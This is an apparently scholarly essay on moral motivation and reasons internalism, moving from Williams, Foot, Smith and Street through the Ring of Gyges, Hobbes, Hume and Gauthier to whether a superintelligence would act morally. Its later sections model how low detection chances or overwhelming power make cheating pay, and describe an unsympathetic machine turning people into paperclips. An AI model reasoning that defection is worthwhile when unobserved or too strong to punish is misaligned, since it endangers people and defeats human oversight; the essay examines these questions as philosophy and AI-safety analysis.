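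The debate's terminology is older than the distinction between having an obligation and seeing that one has it. Rutkowski (2001) names W. D. Falk's "'Ought' and Motivation", from the late 1940s, and William Frankena's "Obligation and Motivation in Recent Moral Philosophy" (1958) as the classics of the debate. Frankena asked whether a person could have an obligation, or see that he had one, without any motivation to fulfil it. These are separate questions, because motivation might be necessary for having an obligation but not for seeing it, or the reverse.

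Stephen Darwall separated the two questions in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, he coined "judgment internalism" for claims about what it takes to judge that one ought to do something, and "existence internalism" for those about what it takes for an obligation or a reason to exist. In 1989, Brink similarly distinguished "appraiser internalism", about the person who judges, from "agent internalism", about the person who has the obligation. Philosophers still use the labels inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) warns that some say "reasons internalism" when they mean moral rationalism.

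A philosopher can accept internalism without reasons internalism, or the reverse:

| Internalism | Reasons internalism | Philosopher | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Smith | Moral judgments motivate rational people, and our reasons depend on what we would want if fully rational |
| Yes | No | McDowell | Seeing clearly what morality requires motivates us, but deliberating from our present motives may not reveal all our reasons |
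| No | Yes | Foot, in the early 1970s | Moral judgments may leave people unmoved, and our reasons depend on our desires or interests |
| No | No | Russ Shafer-Landau | Moral beliefs need not motivate, and some reasons hold whatever we want |

McDowell accepts that a person's reasons would move her if she were perfectly virtuous. But this doesn't limit the reasons someone far from virtuous can have, so philosophers usually count him as an opponent of reasons internalism.

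Two people could therefore agree that Patrick has no reason to help and still disagree about whether he is making a moral judgment. They could also agree that he has a reason but disagree about whether he must feel inclined to act on it. People arguing about superintelligent machines sometimes overlook this second possibility.

### Petrol instead of gin

Williams defended reasons internalism in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and false belief explain why. But Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man *has* a reason to drink it, since he only thinks he has one. So, on Williams's view, our reasons depend on what we could be moved to do by deliberating well, without false beliefs.

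Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than working out how to get what we want. It also includes fitting several projects together, deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining a prospect so vividly that we gain or lose a desire for it. He says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. But deliberation has to start from what he calls a person's "subjective motivational set", which contains loyalties, emotional reactions and commitments as well as desires, and need not be selfish. If deliberating from that set could not lead a person to do something, Williams holds that she has no reason to do it.

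His main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If they say that there is a reason for him to enlist whatever he wants, they are claiming that he has what Williams calls an external reason. Slightly simplified, Williams argues against external reasons in four steps:

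1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. The mere truth of "There is a reason for Owen to enlist" couldn't explain this, since it was supposedly true even when he had no wish to enlist. His coming to *believe* it could.
3. Owen might come to believe it because his family's rhetoric swept him along, but that wouldn't show that the belief was true. A defender of external reasons has to say that he would believe it, and acquire the motivation, if he deliberated correctly.
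4. But deliberation starts from the motives he already has. If it could lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, the defender's claim is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the argument depends heavily on what "could" means in its first step. A reason could plausibly move Owen if he were rational, or perhaps virtuous, but the argument needs the stronger claim that it could move him given his present motives. A defender of external reasons can reply that people sometimes fail to be rational or virtuous because they lack a certain motive. Williams denies that lacking a motive can make someone irrational, but that denial is what his argument was meant to prove.

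If Williams is right, and nothing in Patrick's motivational set would lead him to help, however carefully he thought and however vividly he imagined the victims, then Patrick has no reason to help. Williams stresses that such assumptions about a person's motivations are strong. If a man denies any interest in his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We might similarly suspect that Patrick has some motive to help.

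We can also call Patrick selfish or cruel, whatever his motives are. Williams objects only to calling him irrational, which he considers "bluff" if nothing in Patrick's own motives supports the charge. Williams later suggested that blame can create a reason, because someone who wants other people's respect may gain a reason to help once they blame him for not helping.

None of this commits Williams to externalism. He finds it plausible that a man who believes family honour is a reason for action already has some disposition to act on it. His conclusion is about what reasons people have, and it leaves open whether Patrick is making a moral judgment.

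### Morality and etiquette

If Patrick has no reason to help, we may wonder whether he still has an obligation to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a conflict between three claims: some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever she wants; an act is wrong for someone only if she has a reason not to do it; and she has such a reason only if refraining would serve some desire of hers. The second and third claims together imply that even the wrongness of genocide depends on what the person ordering it wants, which contradicts the first.

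Mackie and Richard Joyce respond that nothing is morally wrong, because moral claims presuppose reasons that don't exist. Gilbert Harman holds that people's obligations vary with their motives. Foot instead gave up moral rationalism, so she could say that genocide is wrong for everyone even though not everyone has a reason to avoid it.

Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971) compares morality with etiquette. In etiquette, one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this applies even to people who sensibly ignore the rule. Likewise, a club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room needn't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal. So a "should" can apply to people regardless of their desires without giving them a reason to comply.

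Foot then argues that if a "should" of this kind always gives people reasons, anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules. If it doesn't, someone has to explain why the moral "should" is special, and Foot thinks its defenders merely insist that it is. She concludes that an "indifferent amoral man" can regard morality as most of us regard etiquette without being inconsistent, though he is still a villain. She writes in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972, quoted in Hauptli's 2013 course notes) that such a man "may deny that he has any reason to trouble his head" about moral demands.

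This may seem to make morality fragile. Foot thinks this is partly because Kant assumed that anyone who isn't acting from duty is pursuing his own happiness. But a person may want to help others more than anything else, and for their sake. She notes that during the German siege, the people of Leningrad were not struck by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city, which they might not have had, stood between them and the Germans.

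Foot's dilemma works against anyone who thinks the word "should" creates reasons. But Virginia can tell Patrick, without mentioning any rule, that he has a reason to help because people are being tortured. Nobody would care about the grammar of an invitation if there were no rule about it, but torture hurts whether or not a rule forbids it. Patrick may still ask why someone else's pain gives *him* a reason, but the comparison with etiquette doesn't show that it gives him none.

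Foot changed her mind about this more than once. According to the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, she first argued that everyone has reason to cultivate the virtues. She changed her view again after her articles of the early 1970s, and later wrote, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, that she had gone wrong by holding "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action". In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that acting justly is part of being practically rational, because justice is an excellence in human beings much as deep roots are in an oak.

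### What can practical reason do?

Like Williams, Korsgaard (1986) thinks that reasons must be able to motivate us, but in *Skepticism about practical reason* she denies that this favours Hume over Kant. She distinguishes two doubts about whether reason can guide action without help from desire. The doubt about content is that reason alone may not tell us to do anything in particular. The doubt about motivation is that reason alone may be unable to move us, whatever it tells us to do. She argues that the second doubt always depends on the first.

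Suppose every rational person accepts some principle, such as Kant's principle that we should act only on rules that we could will everyone to follow. Patrick might still be unmoved by it. But people sometimes accept the premises of a valid argument and fail to draw the conclusion, and we infer that they aren't being fully rational, not that logic has no authority over them. In the same way, Patrick's indifference might show only that he isn't fully rational. It wouldn't show that the principle gives him no reason to help.

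Korsgaard's argument also shows how little Williams's definition excludes. If every rational person can be moved by such a principle, then the capacity to be moved by it belongs to every rational person's motivational set. Patrick could deliberate from that capacity, and he would have an internal reason to help even if he had no sympathy for anyone. To exclude this possibility, Williams has to argue that no such principle exists, which doesn't follow from the requirement that reasons be able to motivate.

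The argument is conditional, though, so Korsgaard still has to produce the principle and show that it requires something recognisably moral. Many philosophers doubt that Kant's version rules out much, since a clever person can usually describe his rule so that it passes. Korsgaard later tried to derive moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent at all.

### What we would want if we knew everything

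Other philosophers tried to work out what rationality requires by asking what people would want if they had all the relevant information. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the fear this way.

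Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual, less informed self to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

The informed self should be treated as an adviser rather than an example to follow. Smith illustrates this with Gary Watson's case of a squash player who has lost and is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. A fully rational player would shake hands, but the actual player has a good reason to stay where he is, and his fully rational self would advise him to do so.

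An informed adviser need not be kind. Railton accepted that a person might have no reason to do what is morally right if his own informed desires didn't favour it. Information can correct mistakes, but Patrick may not be making any, since he already knows what is happening to the victims.

Smith needs a stronger result, because he analyses moral judgments as beliefs about what *everyone* would want if fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* he claims that people who became fully rational, by gaining full information and making their desires coherent, would converge on wanting the same things to happen in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. If he is right, Patrick has a reason to help because a fully rational Patrick would want him to.

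Smith is encouraged by the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for instance about slavery. But the people who came to agree were all human, and most had some sympathy for others and needed their cooperation. Their agreement is weak evidence about an agent who started with very different desires. For this reason, Joyce rejects convergence, though he accepts Smith's theory of reasons. He thinks the desires we would have after correcting all our mistakes depend on the desires we started with.

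### A coherent Caligula

Sharon Street uses extreme cases to make the same point in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). One, taken from Gibbard, is an "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, chooses effective means, and has no desires that conflict with this aim. Imagining his victims' pain more vividly would only make him more eager to cause it.

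Caligula seems to have none of the rational failings on Smith's list. Smith could say that Caligula's desires aren't properly unified, because he minds his own pain but not other people's. But wanting everyone else to suffer is a simple and stable aim. Making an exception of himself in this way is monstrous but not obviously incoherent.

Another possible reply comes from *The Moral Problem*, where Smith discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. On Smith's analysis, the criminal believes that every fully rational person would want this. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance, because nearly everyone disagrees with him and he has no better access to the truth than they do. This reply works against a criminal who has opinions about what rational people would want, but Caligula needn't have any. He can agree that other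 people's informed desires differ from his and continue to torture people.

Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so she accepts that Caligula has reason to do terrible things. Our values still give us excellent reasons to stop him.

If Caligula is possible, fully rational people would not all converge on moral aims, and Smith agrees that there would then be no moral facts of the kind that our judgments describe. Even kind people would have no moral obligations. A fully informed Caligula wouldn't be an amoralist either, because he would know that no act is morally required and so would make no moral judgments that his indifference could conflict with. If rational people would converge on moral aims, a fully rational person would share those aims. Either way, Smith's analysis leaves no room for a fully informed and rational amoralist. Externalists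 will see this as a reason to doubt the analysis, because it seems possible to wonder whether Caligula knows that torture is wrong without first settling what everyone else would want.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Street's title refers to a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which also appears in debates about the goals of AI systems. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes Parfit's description of a man who "cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences", with one exception. He never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday, although when a Tuesday arrives he cares about his experiences in the normal way. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt just as much as it would on any other day.

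Parfit thinks that this preference is irrational even though it rests on no false belief. If he is right, a rational agent must not only be well informed and have coherent desires but also respond to certain facts, such as the fact that something will be agony.

A defender of Street can answer that the man isn't coherent. Suppose his operation is due on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday, when it will be much more painful. On Tuesday morning he cares about the pain he is about to feel, so he pays another £10 to move it back. He has spent £20 and has the same appointment he started with. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports Street's observation that on this interpretation the man's earlier and later selves are effectively at war. We may be reacting to this conflict rather than to the indifference itself.

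We could remove the conflict by supposing that the man doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. But then it is no longer clear that he is in agony, and his choice looks eccentric instead of irrational. So the case supports Parfit less clearly than it first seems. Still, the wasted money doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Even if nobody offered to change the appointment back, most of us would still think that the man had made a terrible mistake on Monday by ignoring how much the operation would hurt.

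Even if Parfit is right, the man's mistake concerns his own pain, while Patrick ignores other people's. Someone who thinks that we all have reason to avoid our own future agony needs a further argument to show that we all have reason to prevent the agony of strangers.

### Reasons that hold whatever we want

Parfit, Thomas Scanlon and others think that some reasons don't depend on our desires. One argument for this view is based on prudence, which Thomas Nagel discussed in 1970. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone will travel to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing any Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to study now, even if she doesn't currently care about her future regrets.

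Another argument compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. A husband with overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair has a reason to believe it, however much he wants not to. If reasons for belief can hold regardless of what we want, reasons for action might too. Defenders of reasons internalism can reply that belief aims at truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire, but this claim about action is close to what their opponents deny.

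Suppose everyone has a reason to help victims of persecution. Moral rationalism would then be true in Patrick's case, but Patrick would still be possible. He may fail to respond to a reason he has, just as the husband may refuse to believe in the affair despite his evidence.

Whether Patrick is mistaken or irrational depends on what he believes about his reasons. If he is Wallace's cynic, he denies that his obligation counts in favour of helping. He is then mistaken about his reasons, as someone might be mistaken about history. He need not be irrational if, like Scanlon, we use that word only for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. If Patrick agrees that he has a strong reason to help and still feels no inclination to, he is irrational in Scanlon's sense. In both cases he could judge that he ought to help and be completely unmoved. An internalist who denies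 this needs an argument about what moral judgments are, and the fact that Patrick has a reason to help doesn't provide one.

A fully informed and rational Patrick is harder to imagine on this view. If full information includes the facts about reasons, he can't be the cynic, and if being rational includes responding to every reason he knows about, he can't be indifferent. But these assumptions make it true by definition that a fully rational person cares about whatever he has reason to care about. Someone who was merely coherent, clever and well informed about everything except reasons might still resemble Caligula.

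Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, gives a reason to doubt that even the facts about reasons could settle what to do. Timothy Williamson holds that we know many truths about what we ought to do, and that these truths don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane argues that such knowledge would still leave open what to do. Patrick could know that he ought to help and still ask whether to do it. Parfit could answer that if Patrick has decisive reason to help, there is nothing left to ask. But Patrick may accept that answer as calmly as he accepted everything Virginia told him.

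## Why should an agent that cannot be punished be moral?

If argument leaves Patrick unmoved, Virginia could warn him that people will think badly of him and may not help him when he is in trouble. Most people have reasons like these to behave well, whatever they think of morality. Philosophers have long asked how much reason a person would still have to be moral if nobody could find out what they did, or do anything about it.

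### The Ring of Gyges

Plato gives the question its classic form in *The Republic*. Glaucon, one of Socrates's companions, tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens a chasm, Gyges climbs in and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He discovers that turning the ring inwards makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

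Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring each to a just man and an unjust man. He says most people believe that both men would steal and kill as they pleased, and that they would be right to, because injustice benefits anyone who can get away with it more than justice does. On this view, justice is a compromise. People would most like to wrong others without being punished, and they most fear being wronged and unable to take revenge, so those too weak to be sure of getting what they want and avoiding what they fear agree not to wrong each other.

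Glaucon doesn't believe this, but he wants Socrates to refute it properly. At the start of Book 2 of Plato's *Republic*, he distinguishes things we want for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures, from things we want only for their results, such as medical treatment. We want health for both reasons, and Socrates thinks the same is true of justice. Glaucon therefore asks him to ignore the results of justice. Socrates must show that a just man whom everyone thinks wicked, and who is tortured and crucified, is better off than an unjust man with wealth, friends and a spotless reputation. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that Socrates can't rely on divine punishment either, because the poets say the gods accept bribes.

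The challenge is to show that being just is better *for the just person*, apart from every reward and penalty. This is a separate question from whether moral judgments motivate, since even internalists allow that a man with the ring might steal reluctantly. But the ring is also a good test of moral motivation. If a man loses all reluctance to steal when he becomes invisible, it was probably fear that held him back before.

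### An ordered soul

Plato's Socrates answers that justice is to the soul what health is to the body. Reason seeks wisdom and the good of the whole soul, spirit seeks honour, and appetite seeks bodily satisfaction and the money that buys it. A person is just if each part does its own job, with reason in charge. In an unjust person the parts fight for control. The ring would hide Gyges's crimes from other people but would not end this conflict in his soul.

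This answer doesn't depend on anyone detecting the injustice. But in 1963 David Sachs objected that it changes the subject. Glaucon asked why he shouldn't steal and kill, and Socrates explains why he should keep his soul in order. The answer works only if people with ordered souls avoid injustice and also do what justice positively requires, such as caring for their parents. Socrates says nobody would expect such a man to embezzle a deposit of gold, but he barely argues for this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* suggests reading it as a "bold empirical hypothesis" about which souls have unjust desires, and finds no argument that people with ordered souls do what justice positively requires.

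Scholars have proposed two ways to fill the gap. The first is that people who know what goodness is want to create order in the world as well as in themselves. However, Socrates says eight times that the ideal city will have to compel its philosophers to rule, so their knowledge may not be enough to make them serve others. The second is that a good upbringing produces both an ordered soul and a love of just actions. This is more plausible, but then the upbringing, rather than the ordered soul, explains the just actions, and someone whose soul became orderly in some other way might not care about justice.

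Street's coherent Caligula is therefore as much a problem for Plato as for Smith. Plato would say that a desire to make others suffer can't rule a soul peacefully. That may be true of most cruel humans, but it isn't obviously true of every possible agent.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Other philosophers have tried to show that justice benefits the just person in the ordinary sense. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a "Foole" who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole knows that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them. But he asks why it would be unreasonable to break one when he would gain by it, especially if the gain made him strong enough to ignore other people's power as well as their complaints.

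Hobbes replies that breaking agreements is too risky to be reasonable. Without a government to protect them, people can't survive alone and need allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join them only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on them to keep misjudging him. If he prospers anyway, he was lucky, and luck doesn't make his choice reasonable. If he seizes a throne, he also teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

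This is a good answer for people of roughly equal strength, which is how Hobbes thinks of us. Earlier in the book, he argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. But the Foole's question was partly about someone who no longer has to fear this. Hobbes replies that the Foole can't reasonably expect to become so powerful, but he gives little reason for someone who already is that powerful to be moral.

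David Hume's "sensible knave" is more careful than the Foole. He is honest nearly all the time and cheats only when he expects to profit without getting caught or doing much damage to the society he depends on. He appears in *Conclusion*, the final section of Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Earlier in that section, Hume asks what use a moral theory could be unless it shows that our duties are also "the true interest of each individual".

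Yet Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He mentions the peace of mind that comes with integrity, and he expects knaves to give in sooner or later to a large temptation and ruin themselves. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether his answer is fully satisfactory. The appeal to peace of mind works only for people whom cheating would trouble, and a disciplined knave with the ring need not fear ruin.

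### How likely must detection be?

A simple example shows how much the case from self-interest depends on detection. Suppose two partners trade repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If a partner detects cheating, she never cooperates again, and both get 1 point in every later round.

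Cheating once gains 2 points immediately. If the partner detects it, the cheater loses 2 points in every later round. Because of the discounting, all the later rounds together are worth 9 times as much as the present one (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on), so the total loss is 18. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected loss is 18*p*. Cooperation therefore does at least as well as cheating only if 18*p* is at least 2, so *p* must be at least 1/9, or about 11%.

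The same threshold applies to someone who plans to cheat in every round until his partner notices:

| Chance of detection each round | Always cooperating | Cheating until detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the ring) | 30 | 50 |
| 5% | 30 | 37.6 |
| 11.1% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 30 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 30 | 14 |

The more patient an agent is, the smaller the chance of detection needed to make it better off cooperating. If each round counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, a chance of roughly 1% is enough. With the ring, the chance is zero, so Gyges does better by cheating however much he cares about the future.

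Power can have the same effect as invisibility. Suppose an agent can get 2.8 points a round without its partner's cooperation, instead of 1. If the partner detects cheating, the agent loses only 0.2 points in each later round, or 1.8 in total. That is less than the 2 points it gained by cheating, so cheating benefits the agent even if detection is certain.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on punishment. He distinguished "straightforward maximizers", who break an agreement whenever they would gain by it, from "constrained maximizers", who keep fair agreements with people like themselves even when they would gain more by breaking them. As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives a person the best results she can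 get in dealings with others who have it, and once she has it, it is rational to act on it.

Parfit (2001) points out that it would benefit us even more to *seem* trustworthy and break promises whenever we expected to gain. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this. We would sometimes fail to hide our real intentions when we negotiated, and others would then exclude us from their agreements.

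How translucent people must be for trustworthiness to pay depends on the payoffs. In a single deal with a constrained maximizer, using the same payoffs as before, a trustworthy agent gets 3. An untrustworthy agent gets 5 if the partner misjudges it, and 1 if the partner recognizes that it is untrustworthy and refuses to cooperate. So being trustworthy pays only if the partner recognizes untrustworthy agents more than half the time. If partners sometimes mistake trustworthy agents for untrustworthy ones, they must recognize untrustworthy agents even more often for trustworthiness to pay.

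Gauthier's argument therefore fails for an agent whose mind nobody can read. It also fails for an agent that doesn't want what its partners can offer. If it could get 3 points without any agreement, it would gain nothing by being trustworthy, even if everyone could read its mind.

Gauthier accepted part of this, holding that animals and severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Hume had similarly thought that if there were rational creatures far too weak to resist us, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. We might all be that weak compared with a sufficiently powerful agent, and it might lack the humanity that Hume relied on.

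Parfit also rejects the last step of the argument. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that the threats no longer work. Taking the drug is rational, but his actions under its influence are still irrational. Likewise, it may be rational to become someone who keeps promises, but still irrational, by the standard of self-interest, to keep a particular promise.

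### What every agent must claim

Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) applies to Gyges whether or not anyone can see or stop him, because it assumes only that he acts for purposes. Simplified and applied to Gyges, it has seven steps:

1. Gyges acts for a purpose, so he regards that purpose as good by whatever standards he has.
2. He can't act successfully for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so he must regard these as necessary goods.
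3. He must therefore accept "I must have freedom and well-being".
4. So he must claim a right to them. If he denied having this right, he would be accepting that others may take them away and that he may be left without them, which contradicts step 3.
5. He must claim the right simply because he is an agent with purposes. If he claimed it only because he was a Lydian, say, he would have to admit that he would have no right if he weren't one.
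6. Every other agent with purposes must then have the same right.
7. So he ought to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as his own.

Gewirth called the resulting supreme principle of morality the Principle of Generic Consistency (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*). Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2021) set out the contradictions behind steps 4 and 5 in more detail.

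Step 4 is open to doubt. A chess player may think she must keep her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Gyges could similarly be determined to keep his freedom, and fight anyone who threatened it, without thinking they were doing anything wrong.

Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, calls the right in step 4 only "prudential", meaning that Gyges claims it for the sake of his own purposes. It becomes moral when he has to extend it to everyone. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) notes that critics have concentrated on this move. If a prudential right is just something Gyges must demand from his own point of view, consistency requires him to admit that the king must make the same demand from *his*. Gyges can admit that and still kill him, just as the chess player can admit that her opponent has the same reason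 to want to win. If the right is instead a claim about what other people ought to do, step 7 follows more easily, but it is less clear why Gyges has to make such a claim.

Even a sound proof that immorality is inconsistent might not change what an amoralist does. Robert Nozick imagined telling an immoral man that he must give up either immorality or consistency. The man replies that he would rather give up consistency. A perfectly rational agent couldn't make that choice. But if Gewirth's argument led such an agent to judge that it ought to respect others, externalists would still ask whether the judgment had to motivate it.

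### Could Gyges decline to be an agent?

Korsgaard later tried to derive moral requirements from agency itself, an approach called constitutivism. A house that lets in the rain is defective as a house, and a builder can't dismiss the complaint by saying that she doesn't care about shelter, because making a shelter is part of building a house. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that actions have a built-in standard too. An action must come from the agent as a whole, not just from an impulse in her. This requires her to act on a principle that she can accept as holding generally, which is roughly Kant's requirement. Korsgaard also argues that reasons must be shareable, so other people's reasons count for the agent as well. On this view, Gyges's crimes are defective as actions, whether or not anyone sees them.

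Korsgaard takes the idea of a unified soul partly from Plato, and Sachs's objection also applies to her, because a person can be unified without being just. G. A. Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who lives faithfully by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard thinks the Mafioso is committed to valuing his own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. But the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's is open to the same doubt as Gewirth's step from Gyges to the king.

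Another objection, which David Enoch raised in 2006, is that even if being an agent required being moral, someone could ask why he should be an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim agents must have. If we tell him that his behaviour doesn't count as action, he can reply that he is happy with that. Similarly, the rules of chess give us a reason to protect our king only if we have a reason to play chess.

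Constitutivists often reply that agency is inescapable. We can stop playing chess, but anyone who looks for reasons for or against being an agent is already acting as one. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because being unable to leave a game doesn't give us a reason to play it well. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) offers a better reply, that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. In the same way, parents can have reasons to look after their children even if they had no reason to become parents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also concludes that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority.

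The more serious difficulty is finding an account of agency that is both inescapable and morally demanding. If being an agent means only choosing effective ways to pursue one's aims, Gyges can't easily avoid being one, but he is already very good at it. If it also means treating other people's reasons as one's own, he isn't fully an agent, but he seems able to rule Lydia without doing that.

### Is it a mistake to ask?

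H. A. Prichard thought all these answers were attempts to do something impossible. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he describes someone who finds his duties inconvenient and begins to wonder whether he has any reason to do them. Like Glaucon, this man feels that he ought to but wants proof.

Prichard calls the demand for proof "illegitimate". Showing someone that honesty will make them happier may make them want to be honest, but it doesn't show that they *ought* to be. If we say instead that honesty produces good results, they can ask why they ought to produce good results. Prichard concludes that we can only recognise an obligation directly, somewhat as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. On his view, someone who doubts that they ought to repay a debt should think carefully about the debt and the person they owe it to, since no general theory will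 help them.

This explains what seems wrong with the answers from self-interest even where they work. A man who repays his debts only because he might be caught if he didn't, say with a 20% chance, has a reason to behave well, but that reason isn't what makes repaying them right. Prichard's view also suggests that Glaucon made the task harder than necessary by asking Socrates to prove that the just man is happier. If Prichard is right, Gyges ought not to kill the king even if killing him would make Gyges happier.

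But Prichard is addressing someone who doubts that he has a duty, and Patrick doesn't doubt it. He could agree that the obligation to help is self-evident and that asking for proof would be a mistake, and still not care. Perhaps no proof could make him care, and Virginia should try to change what he cares about instead.

### People the amoralist already loves

Williams takes this approach in *Morality* (1972). His "amoralist" is indifferent to moral considerations, whether or not he makes moral judgments, so the term covers more people than it does in the debate about internalism. Williams has in mind the kind of gangster seen in films, who is ruthless to most people but devoted to a few.

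According to course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), the gangster might look after his mother because "she's sick" or "she needs me", so he already knows what it is like to do something because another person needs it. But he capriciously gives such thoughts a lot of weight for some people and little for others. Strangers also get sick and need help, and he might come to care about them if he imagined their lives more fully. Williams thinks he needs wider sympathies and some sense of fairness more than he needs an argument.

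The suggestion is attractive because it starts from a concern the gangster already has instead of trying to prove that he must have it. It can still fail, because he could understand that a stranger's mother is just as sick as his own and care only about his own. On Williams's later view of reasons, he might then have no reason to help the stranger. But people do come to care about strangers in this way, for example through novels or friendships. The ring makes no difference, because the gangster doesn't look after his mother to avoid punishment.

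Hume thought that everyone has at least a little benevolence. Human nature, he wrote, contains "some particle of the dove" along with the wolf and the serpent. Even if this benevolence were too weak to move a finger, it would lead us to prefer what is good for mankind when nothing else was at stake. If Hume is right, every human being who found Gyges's ring would have some concern for others that Williams's argument could start from.

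An agent with no sympathy at all, as some artificial agents might be, could know exactly what the gangster's mother needed and predict how she would suffer without it. But if it had never done anything for someone's sake, it would have no concern for one person that we could ask it to extend to others. Williams thought it would be idiotic to try to argue a person like this into morality, and he denied that this undermines morality for the rest of us. He may well be right about that, but it would not protect anyone in such an agent's power.

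## Does internalism imply that a superintelligence would act morally?

A superintelligence, as Bostrom uses the word, is a mind that far outperforms humans in almost every area of thought. If such a machine cared about nobody and were stronger than all of us, neither sympathy nor fear of punishment would restrain it. Some people hope that it would behave well anyway, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and be moved to do it. Häggström (2018) examined this idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* as one of four challenges to the standard account of what a superintelligence would want, and found all four inconclusive.

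### From moral truth to moral motivation

The argument has five steps:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them.
3. So a superintelligence would know what it morally ought to do.
4. Necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. (This is internalism.)
5. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what it morally ought to do.

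Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the required combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. He calls the second step "moral cognitivism", a term that usually refers to the view that moral judgments are beliefs, but he uses it for a claim about what agents can find out. His version of the fourth step is much stronger than the one above, because it requires that moral knowledge compel an intelligent agent to act.

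Each premise is fairly popular on its own. Dung notes that about 65% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably smaller, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

Non-cognitivists have the simplest explanation of why moral judgments motivate, but their view doesn't help this argument. If judging that killing is wrong is a matter of being against killing, a machine won't come to be against it merely by learning more facts.

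### A machine that makes no moral judgments

Suppose a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips says that killing is wrong and then starts turning people into paperclips. Dung argues that simple internalism doesn't rule this out and implies only that the machine wasn't making a moral judgment when it said that killing is wrong.

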